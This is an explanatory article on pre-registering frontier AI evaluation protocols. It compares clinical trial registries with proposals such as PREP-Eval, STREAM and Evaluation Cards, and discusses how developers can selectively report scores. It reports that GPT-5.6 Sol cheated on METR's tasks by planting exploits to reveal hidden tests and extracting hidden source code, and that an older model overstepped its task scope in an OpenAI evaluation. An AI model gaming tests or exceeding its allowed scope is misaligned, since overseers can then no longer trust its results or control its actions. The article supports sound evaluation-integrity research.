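# Pre-registration and public registries for frontier model evaluation protocols

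## What pre-registration is and why it is proposed for frontier models

Pre-registration is a practice in which researchers, before seeing any results, write down how they will run and judge a study and file the dated plan where nobody can silently alter it. Medical researchers have done this on a large scale for clinical trials since 2005, and psychologists and economists have since adopted their own versions. Several proposals would extend the practice to tests of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time of testing. The tester would file an evaluation protocol, a written plan that covers the question, the exact model version, the tasks, the procedure, the scoring, any thresholds and the analysis.

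Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network without human help. In March, it files its protocol with a registry, a maintained collection of protocols with identifiers, dates and version histories. It cites the protocol's identifier in the report it publishes in May. Its primary outcome, the one result named in advance as the answer to the main question, is the share of 40 simulated networks that the model gets into within 24 hours. The developer also sets a threshold, a result that triggers a stated action. If the share is 20% or more, it will hold back the release. Comparing the observed share with 20% is confirmatory analysis, because the developer settled on that comparison before seeing results. If somebody later notices that the model did best on networks with old mail servers and splits the data accordingly, that is exploratory analysis.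 Exploratory analysis may produce the most useful finding in the report, but a pattern found this way can't be independently checked on the same networks.

Some journals offer a stricter arrangement, the registered report, which *Cortex* introduced in 2013. The journal sends the plan to peer reviewers before any data exist and, if they approve it, commits to publishing the finished study whatever the results. In the example, a reviewer could object in March that 24 hours is too short, while the developer can still change the plan. Ordinary pre-registration involves no such review, so a registered plan can still be badly designed.

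### How trial registration arose

In medicine, a sponsor could run several trials of a drug and publish only the ones it liked, so the studies available to doctors made the drug look better than it was. The US Congress took a first step in 1997 by requiring the National Institutes of Health to build a public registry for trials of experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening conditions. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000 and at first held mainly studies that the Institutes had funded, according to its own chronology, *History, Policies, and Laws*.

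A rule from journal editors changed researchers' habits. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it publicly by the time they enrolled the first patient. *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect in 2005, and over 40,000 by April 2007. It also notes that investigators and sponsors had feared a heavy burden and a loss of competitive advantage. AI developers probably have similar fears today.

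In 2007, Congress widened the range of trials that sponsors must register, required summary results, including adverse events, for certain trials, and added penalties of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal grant money. By the end of the decade, registration was enforced through both publication and law. Journal editors could enforce it because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. AI developers don't depend on journals in this way, because they publish their own model reports (the documents on a model's tests and risks that they also call system cards).

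The current editors' policy, ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, requires registration at or before the time the first patient consents, while US law generally allows 21 days after the first participant enrols. ClinicalTrials.gov accepts studies at any time, even after they finish, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An entry there therefore does not show pre-registration unless its dates show that the study was registered before it began. ICMJE treats the day the investigator first submitted the material as the registration date, and holds that registering a trial retrospectively serves none of the purposes of registration. It also does not accept entries with missing or uninformative fields, or entries the public cannot see, such as those for medical devices that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps in a "lock box" until the device is approved.

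### What a trial registration fixes and what it leaves open

The World Health Organization (WHO) currently lists 24 items that a complete trial registration must contain. Among other things, the investigator must state who may take part, what each group will receive (for a drug, this may include the dose, frequency and duration), how many people the trial will enrol, and the primary outcome, including how and when it will be measured. WHO's example of a primary outcome is depression, measured on the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after the end of treatment. If an investigator registers that outcome but reports anxiety at six weeks instead without saying so, a reader who looks up the entry will notice the change.

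The list does not require an analysis plan. Investigators who have registered the Beck score at 18 weeks can still choose later whether to compare average scores, changes since the start, or the share of patients who fell below some cut-off, and how to handle patients who dropped out. Those decisions belong in a separate document, the statistical analysis plan. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, the protocol gives the main features of the analysis, with the full technical detail in the statistical plan. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* advises researchers to register the statistical plan too, before analysis begins, and in enough detail that another analyst with the same data would get the same results.

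US rules require less. The regulation that implements the 2007 law, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, defines a protocol as the written description of a trial's objectives, design and methods, which "may" include statistical considerations. Investigators upload the full protocol and statistical plan when they report results, as Tulane University's *ClinicalTrials.Gov Assistance* instructs its staff to do. The public therefore can't see the detailed plan until the results are reported, and has to rely on the document's stated date to know when it was written.

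The guideline for reporting finished trials covers some of the gap. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask authors to give for every outcome the variable, how they expressed it (as a final value or a change from baseline, for example), how they aggregated it across patients, and the timepoint. Authors should also report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, and say which additional analyses they had planned and which they thought of later. However, in the studies reviewed in *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, discrepancies between planned and published analyses were common, and authors rarely explained them.

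An AI registry copied item by item from the WHO list would have the same gap, and a larger one. None of the 24 items is a threshold or a decision rule (the rule that turns results and thresholds into a conclusion or an action). The list also does not require anyone to say how they will score a participant who cheats, which matters for AI evaluations because models sometimes cheat.

### What is different about testing a model

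A clinical trial may take years, and each patient goes through it once, whereas an AI model can repeat a test the next day with one setting changed. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in twelve configurations at its launch in September 2026, at a cost of about $17,000 to $50,000 each. These are small sums for an organisation that trains frontier models, so it can look at a score, adjust something, run the test again and publish whichever attempt it prefers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call this "benchmaxxing".

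Evaluators also have many choices to make about how to run the model. They always test it inside a harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers between steps and what happens when its memory fills up. They also set the prompts, the computing budget, the amount of reasoning allowed and the number of attempts, and they sometimes train the model further for the task. They call the whole effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation". The closest equivalent in a trial registration is perhaps WHO's field for the dose and duration of a treatment, but a harness is harder to specify than a drug's dose because it has thousands of lines of code, while a dose has only a few natural values.

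Developers often design evaluations, run them on their own models and report the results in their own launch material. OpenAI did this for Astra with a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond the scope it was given when a task is difficult or impossible. The company reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, overstepped 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. These figures may be sound, but a reader of the launch post cannot independently check whether OpenAI chose the tasks before or after it saw how Astra behaved on them.

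The least familiar difference is in which result the developer hopes for. A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, and the developer hopes to find nothing because a low score may permit release. A weak prompt, a short time limit or a clumsy harness can easily produce a low score without any dishonesty. A developer who welcomes that score has less reason to look for faults in the set-up than someone who dislikes it.

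OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates that search on a benchmark where the company wanted a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that give the player no instructions. The result puzzled OpenAI, and staff who read through the model's attempts found two problems in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. The company argues that these settings match how people actually use its products, which seems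 fair, but it went looking for that argument after it had seen the score.

### Two results from 2026

Both of the following cases come from evaluators outside the developer who published the alternatives alongside the headline figure. The cases show how much discretion an honest tester has and are not evidence of misconduct.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) ran its suite of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had from any public model tested on the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one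 task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR counted them as successes, the estimate would exceed 270 hours, far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs would give an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but would leave several of the most informative long tasks without data. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three are for the same model and the same recorded behaviour.

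METR had a standing rule for which of the three numbers to treat as the default, which is part of what a registered protocol would provide. METR still considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol does not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A dated plan can stop a tester from choosing among numbers after seeing them, but the usefulness of those numbers still depends on the test.

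For Astra, the choice was which harness to use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features that the model's maker designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve reasoning between requests and summarize the conversation when it grows long, which is much the same as what OpenAI had argued for in July.

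| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%, and anyone who wanted a single number could choose from across that range. ARC Prize defends both of its harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own equipment. The foundation now reports both results with labels, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but a release decision also requires someone to say beforehand which score counts.

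The comparison that spread after the launch still omitted the labels, setting Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. TNW admits that its own coverage carried the mismatched pair. It also reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The draft that journalists received under embargo gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's figure for the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and the live post gave 99.99%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered *Fortune* an innocent explanation, that checkpoints, harnesses and grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch.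 He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, a competitor. But even if the changes were innocent, an outsider could reconstruct them only because somebody had happened to archive the page.

### Three aims

People usually want pre-registration of model tests for one of three reasons, and a scheme that serves one can do nothing for the others.

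One aim is to prevent selective reporting, where a tester tries many set-ups or analyses and reports the convenient one. This requires a detailed protocol. If a developer registers only "we will test the model on ARC-AGI-3", it can still report any of the twelve cells in the table above. It would have to name the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of runs and the treatment of invalid attempts, and somebody would then have to compare the final report with the plan. This aim also takes the most work to achieve, since frontier models change quickly and a detailed plan will often need amending for good reasons. Clinical trials have the same problem, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends allowing amendments and recording each one in a new version of the protocol.

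Another worry is that a developer will promise to add safeguards if a model passes a threshold, then reinterpret the threshold once the model passes it. A short document can prevent this if it states the rule exactly. For example, a hypothetical rule might require extra security when a model's time horizon exceeds 20 hours. METR's default estimate for Sol is 11.3 hours, which is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval around that estimate is 40 hours, and discarding the cheating runs gives an estimate of 71 hours. The 20-hour threshold therefore commits the developer to very little unless the rule also states how to score cheating and whether to use the central estimate or the upper end of the interval.

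The remaining aim is to make unpublished tests visible. This requires almost no detail. If a registry lists a test's title, date and responsible organisation, people know that the test exists and can ask why if no result appears. ICMJE lists preventing selective publication among the main purposes of trial registration, which is why it refuses entries in the lock box. If a developer deposits a plan in confidence with a government institute, the institute can check that the developer keeps to its planned analysis and thresholds, but this does not help the public, who never learn of the deposit. The public can also be left uninformed when the tester is independent. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result and that it understood the review to concern only confidential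 details, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

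## The proposals and how much each would fix in advance

### Earlier attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers experimented with pre-registration before anyone proposed it for frontier models. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on the idea in 2020 and 2021. The workshops used the registered report format, in which reviewers judge a question and an experimental plan before researchers run the experiments.

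Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer made a similar case for research on language technology in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021). They drew up questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study, and argued that the field should also adopt registered reports. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied with a dialogue, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023). The dangers they discussed included that registration would favour studies that confirm a hypothesis over studies that explore, that people would register ideas only to claim them first, and that researchers would register "predictions" of results they already knew.

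The danger of late predictions is greater with frontier models, because a developer can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it the next morning. The concern about exploration seems weaker. OpenAI found the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because its staff read through puzzling attempts. A registered plan would probably not have included this step, but it would not have prevented it. It would only have required OpenAI to report the original score as the planned result and label the improved one as later work.

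These efforts do not seem to have changed the field's habits much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites pre-registration in the social sciences and reproducibility checklists in machine learning as reforms that helped those disciplines. Authors usually fill in such a checklist when they submit a finished paper, after they know their results.

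### Lodging the plan before the test

The European Union's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models present systemic risk. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Patricia Paskov and colleagues, offers advice to these companies and to outside evaluators, policymakers and academics. Paskov and colleagues divide an evaluation into design, implementation, execution and documentation, and recommend pre-registration at the design stage. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the RAND checklist includes pre-registering the analysis, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget, and giving baseline scores for comparison. Developers are not required to follow these suggestions.

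Paskov is also one of the authors of a much fuller scheme, the "Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations", or PREP-Eval. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. **Goals.** The team states the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success, including the metrics and how uncertain they may be.
2. **Design.** It chooses its methods, justifies them and specifies the analysis.
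3. **Project plan.** It drafts a plan, circulates it for comment and, at step 3.2, submits the protocol to a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilot tests and then the full experiment.
5. **Analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions.** It interprets the results, decides what to do next and, at step 6.4, completes the registration with a final report that explains any deviations from the plan.

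Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six applications. In one, a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) looks for prompts that make GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, produce a high rate of false statements. At the design phase, the team would list the ways of generating hostile prompts (by hand, automatically or both) and justify its choice. It could register the search method, the number of attempts, who or what judges whether a statement is false, and the rate that counts as high, but not the prompts themselves, because the exercise is meant to find them. If the team left the rate open, it could find prompts that produce false statements 30% of the time and then decide that 30% is high.

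The other applications include a customer-service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. None of the six decides whether a developer may release a frontier model. They show a team that has never written a protocol how to fill one in, but they are not evidence that registering a plan changes what testers report.

*PREP-Eval*, the accompanying paper by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". The team can return to an earlier stage whenever it finds that it made a poor choice there. Pilot tests come after registration, and if they reveal a problem, the team adjusts the protocol and documents the change. This is sensible, since testers often discover that a task is broken only when they run it. Step 5.1 is harder to justify, because the team looks through the full data for unexpected patterns and adjusts the analysis plan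 before carrying out the "planned" analysis at step 5.2.

In the earlier example, the developer tests its model on 40 simulated networks and has a 20% threshold for holding back the release. Suppose the model gets into nine networks, or 22.5%. While exploring the data, the team decides that five of those nine were unrealistically easy and removes them from the analysis. The model has now got into four of 35, or about 11%, so the developer can release it. The five networks may have been faulty, but the team looked for faults after it knew the score, and it may not have examined the 31 networks the model failed to get into with the same care.

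PREP-Eval permits this as long as the final report explains the change. The protection therefore depends on someone comparing the report from step 6.4 with the protocol from step 3.2. A stricter rule would keep the original 22.5% as the primary outcome and present the 11% beside it as exploratory analysis.

The scheme also gives less protection against a developer that reinterprets its own threshold. The team has to define success in the first phase and could set a threshold there. But it decides on further training, further evaluation or deployment at step 6.3, after seeing the results, and no earlier step requires it to say which result would lead to which decision. That requirement would be easy to add, because the protocol already has a place for success criteria.

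Carro and colleagues intend PREP-Eval for any kind of AI. They include frontier developers among its users but think it would help small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations most. They also suggest that a client could write the protocol into an evaluation contract. This may be their most practical way to enforce it, because a company that hires an outside tester could refuse a report without a registered plan. It works less well when a developer tests its own model, because no client is involved.

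Their main argument for the scheme is that AI developers, like drug companies, have an incentive to report good news. They observe that recent model reports from large developers contain very little about why the developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others and left them out. They also write that most jurisdictions require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance. This overstates the requirement, since neither WHO's list nor the US registry requires a full analysis plan at registration. In this respect, PREP-Eval would require more of an AI evaluator than trial registration requires of a drug company.

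### Asking about the plan afterwards

STREAM applies at the end of the process, when the developer writes its model report. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be easy to extend to other dangers. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their criteria set out both a minimum and what a report needs for full credit, so an outsider can use them to grade a published report. The grade covers only the reporting, so a developer that describes a weak test thoroughly can score well.

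One criterion, on falsification, requires the developer to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it pre-registered that reading of the evidence, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer shared its "3 of 5" decision rule with the UK and US government institutes.

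A rule of this kind is useful because developers run several tests and the results often disagree. Suppose a model matches human experts on three of five biology tests. A developer with no rule can point to the other two and argue that the model would fail at some stage of building a weapon. If the developer has already told a government institute that three out of five would be enough for concern, it has to accept that conclusion or explain in public why it changed its mind.

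The rule still leaves open how to run each of the five tests. Another STREAM sample gives three average scores for Apex 2.7 on the same evaluation. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding, the software that supports a model as it works through a task. With that scaffolding, a larger computing allowance and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. If a pass required 60%, the model would pass only under the last set of conditions. A developer that had fixed "3 of 5" but not the conditions could still decide whether the model passed by choosing which conditions to use.

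McCaslin and colleagues address this through disclosure. A report must name the exact model version, describe how the developer prompted the model and which tools it provided, and either give results under major alternative conditions or state that the developer did not test any. For full credit on elicitation, it must also state the limits on computing resources. They hope that routinely reporting alternative conditions will discourage cherry-picking. It probably would, but readers cannot tell whether a developer that reports three conditions tried only three. An advance plan that named the conditions would let readers check the report against it.

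The falsification criterion is also mildly worded. A developer only has to state whether it pre-registered, so one that says it did not would seem to meet the criterion. Even this would be better than silence, because readers could count the admissions and ask about them. A developer may also give one answer for all its evaluations, which suits a rule about the overall conclusion but reveals little about the plan for any single test.

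Developers need the option of giving their plans to a third party because a detailed public plan for a biological weapons test could help somebody build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could handle the registered plan in the same way. However, outsiders who grade the reports cannot detect a test that the developer never reports.

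*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) also starts from published results. Its platform collects scores from leaderboards, papers and company announcements and puts them in a common format so that readers can see what information is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The framework behind it includes an item called "development and design preregistration", under which a test's developers would register its design beforehand.

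The item comes from a review of the literature. Reuel and colleagues found 748 candidate papers, kept 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They then sorted these into five categories that follow an evaluation from design to publication. The item therefore records something that researchers have recommended and does not establish that evaluators do it. (Reuel and colleagues did pre-registration themselves, for the review.)

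Registering a benchmark's design also differs from registering a particular run of it. Even if the makers of a puzzle benchmark registered its design years before a new model existed, a developer could still run that model in twelve configurations and publish only the best score. Reuel and colleagues list the protocol for a run separately, under "before execution".

Reuel and colleagues' platform draws on information that is already public. It does not hold protocols fixed before a run, which they leave to linked registration systems. They worry that requiring evaluators to supply unpublished information would recreate the burden that limited the uptake of earlier reporting tools. They also make every field optional for this reason.

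On the platform, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores diverged by more than the platform's 5% cut-off in 51.9% of the groups. These headline findings do not include a count of pre-registered evaluations.

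These figures can support arguments for or against pre-registration. If only one party has tested a model on a benchmark, there is no second score to compare, and a dated plan is one of the few remaining checks. But evaluators who don't publish their prompt template with the results seem unlikely to publish it beforehand. That makes Reuel and colleagues' caution about adding forms reasonable, although ICMJE overcame similar reluctance in medicine.

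### Government institutes and think tanks

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government bodies with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The guide's glossary calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations and describes it as "documenting, reviewing, iterating, and approving the experiments and draft reports of results" before the evaluator starts onboarding the model.

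Drafting the report early is useful because an evaluator who writes "the model got into __ of 40 networks, which is above/below our threshold" has to settle the main outcome and the comparison before filling in the blank. But the definition does not include a registry, a time stamp or anyone outside the evaluator's organisation. A team could follow it completely and still keep the approved plan on its own server, where the team could later alter the file. Pre-registration in the sense used here also needs a custodian, a body that holds the lodged protocol.

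The glossary is the only place where the guide mentions pre-registration by name. The steps themselves require evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for, and to define the ability they want to measure, before they run anything. They also include a safeguard that does some of the same work. Evaluators should divide the test questions into separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
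- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they use only for the final result

This prevents evaluators from adjusting a prompt until it happens to suit the questions they report on, but it also makes the results less precise. A benchmark of 100 questions might leave 25 for the evaluation set, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a 95% margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark would not need such a large share for tuning.

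An outsider also cannot tell from the final report whether the evaluator used the evaluation set once or five times. A registered protocol could help by recording, before the final run, how the questions were divided and which settings the evaluator chose after tuning. The two methods therefore complement each other, but neither ensures that the evaluator tried hard enough during tuning. Too little effort is the more important worry when a developer hopes for a low score.

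The guide covers only automated evaluations (those graded by software) that someone else has already built. It excludes red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps human users, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover thresholds or release decisions. The Network says much of the advice also applies to agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but it refers readers to other guides for the details. Many of the most important tests for frontier models, including METR's software tasks, are agentic.

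To prevent and detect cheating, the Network recommends limiting internet access, isolating the test environment and scanning the records for suspicious behaviour. It says evaluators should document any problem they find and assess whether to repeat the affected part of the test, so they make that decision after seeing what happened. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, so a protocol for such a test should also include the rule for scoring them.

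The Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's suggestions serve the same three goals. Internal validity means, roughly, that a score reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw in how the evaluator ran or analysed the test. A developer could give a regulator its lodged plan as part of the evidence for internal validity.

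In a series of posts by Network members, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It does not ask them to fix a plan in advance, so an evaluator could state the purpose only in the final report and fit it to the result. For example, a team that set out to find the most a model could do might get a low score from a quick test with simple prompts, then report it as a measure of "typical use".

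The post's advice on secrecy would be easier to apply to registration. It separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they can share with the model's developer and with trusted bodies such as governments. A custodian could do the same by publishing an entry that names the test and keeping the tasks in a confidential file.

Think tanks have recently focused on who does the testing. Several large AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator inside a company still has to choose a harness and a scoring rule, and without pre-registration, outsiders won't know when it chose them.

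The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concerns a US executive order, EO 14409, under which national security agencies are building a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the piece, objects that the process has no outside experts to catch errors.

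She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, and that the US standards agency NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Published criteria would fix one rule before anybody applies it. Neither proposal is a pre-registered test plan, but they could support one. A research centre with cleared staff and no funding from AI developers could hold a dated copy of the classified threshold and check whether the agency had changed it for a particular model.

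### How the proposals compare

The proposals have less independent support than their number suggests. Paskov led RAND's suggestions, Anka Reuel led *Evaluation Cards*, and both co-wrote PREP-Eval. The Network's guide lists RAND's suggestions in its bibliography. The proposals come from a fairly small group of researchers who reached similar views partly by working together.

None of the proposals has nearly the force of ICMJE's refusal to publish unregistered trials. A poor STREAM grade might embarrass a developer, and a client could make PREP-Eval a condition of a contract, but a developer that tests its own model can ignore both. The proposals also fix different things in advance, so a developer that wanted both to prevent selective reporting and to bind itself to a threshold would have to combine PREP-Eval's detailed protocol with a decision rule like the one in STREAM's example.

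| Proposal | Evaluations covered | What testers would fix in advance, and who would see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk under EU law | The analysis, at the design stage | Recommendation |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | The evidence that would change the overall conclusion, lodged publicly or with a credible third party | Graded criterion in a voluntary standard; the developer states whether it registered |
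| Carro and colleagues, PREP-Eval | Any AI evaluation | Goals, success criteria, methods and analysis, in a time-stamped repository; the team may change them if it explains why | Voluntary protocol; a client could require it by contract |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | Published benchmark results of all kinds | The design of a test before anyone builds it, in a separate registration system | Item in a framework with optional fields |
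| International Network | Automated evaluations by third parties | Purpose, ability measured and a separate evaluation set; the glossary adds internal approval of experiments and a draft report | Best practice, but the steps do not mention registration |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Evaluations of language models and systems built on them | No advance plan | Advice on disclosure |
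| Federation of American Scientists | The US government's classified cyber tests | Public criteria for trusted partners | Recommendation to the US government |

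## When to fix the protocol

ICMJE's rule works because a trial has a clear beginning. The investigator has no results to look at until the first patient consents, and the hospital's records show when that patient consented. A model test has no comparable moment, because the developer has probably had checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for months by the time it writes a protocol for a new model. Staff can try a few of the test tasks on a checkpoint in an afternoon, and only the company's own logs will show that they did.

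Researchers who reuse existing data have a similar problem. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* sorts registrations into four categories, according to what has already happened to the data:

- The data do not exist yet.
- The data exist, but nobody has observed them.
- Other people have seen the data, but the researcher has not.
- The researcher has the data but has not run the planned analysis.

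The further down the list a category is, the more researchers have to certify. In the first they state only that the data do not exist, while in the last they must confirm that they have not calculated even summary statistics for the plan and explain why any earlier analysis does not compromise the plan.

A developer that registers a test on 40 simulated networks in March could truthfully choose the first category, because nobody has run the model on those networks. But if its engineers spent the winter watching earlier checkpoints break into similar networks, its real position is closer to the last category.

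*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration template for behavioural experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants. Researchers would confirm that they have not begun collecting data and disclose their pilot work: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro admits that researchers can lie on the form.

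In her own simulation, she tested whether models show anchoring, a tendency to let an arbitrary number sway an estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have searched privately for a combination to support almost any conclusion and then registered that combination.

The economist John Horton and two colleagues argue that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching. Her reply seems right, but only if researchers register before they start searching.

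### Four possible moments

A developer could register before it builds the test. This would stop it from choosing tasks that it already knows its model is bad at. But nobody knows yet whether the tasks work. If the simulated networks have a fault that makes them impossible to break into, a score of 0% doesn't measure the model's ability. The developer then has to amend the plan, and readers have to work out whether each amendment fixes a fault or manipulates the result. Early registration therefore suits the question and the threshold better than the details of the harness.

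Registering **after piloting on older models** avoids many of these amendments. Vaccaro would let researchers register in stages, with rules for responding to pilot results. In her example, if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and if it exceeds 90%, they switch to harder items from a backup set. The Center for Open Science also recommends writing such choices as a tree of "if-then" rules. For the network test, the developer could run the pilot on last year's model and register a rule to drop any network that a human expert cannot break into within 24 hours. PREP-Eval schedules its pilots after registration, and running them on an older model would let the team repair the test without learning the new model's score.

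But a developer can use an older model's scores to predict the new model's. The Center for Open Science warns researchers who follow the same people over several years that each round of data is likely to be highly correlated with the last. Similarly, a new model tends to resemble its predecessor. If last year's model got into 12% of the networks, the developer can guess roughly how this year's will score and set the threshold just above that. The developer should therefore disclose the pilot scores and justify the threshold by the harm that a model at that level could do. A pilot on an older model can also miss problems that only newer models cause. For example, it might not have shown METR how much its rule for scoring cheating would matter for GPT-5.6 Sol.

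The developer could instead register **before the final checkpoint exists**. Nobody can have tuned the test to the exact final model at that point, though they may have tuned it to a similar one. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Early checkpoints help testers find bugs, but testing them also gives a preview of the final result.

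A developer also has some freedom to decide which checkpoint is final. If the model gets into 25% of the networks, the company can train it further, test it again and call the new version the final one. More safety training can be a sensible response to a bad result, but the developer should state in the protocol beforehand whether it will repeat the test after further training, and commit to reporting both scores. Because it cannot yet name the exact version that will be final, it has to register a rule for identifying that version.

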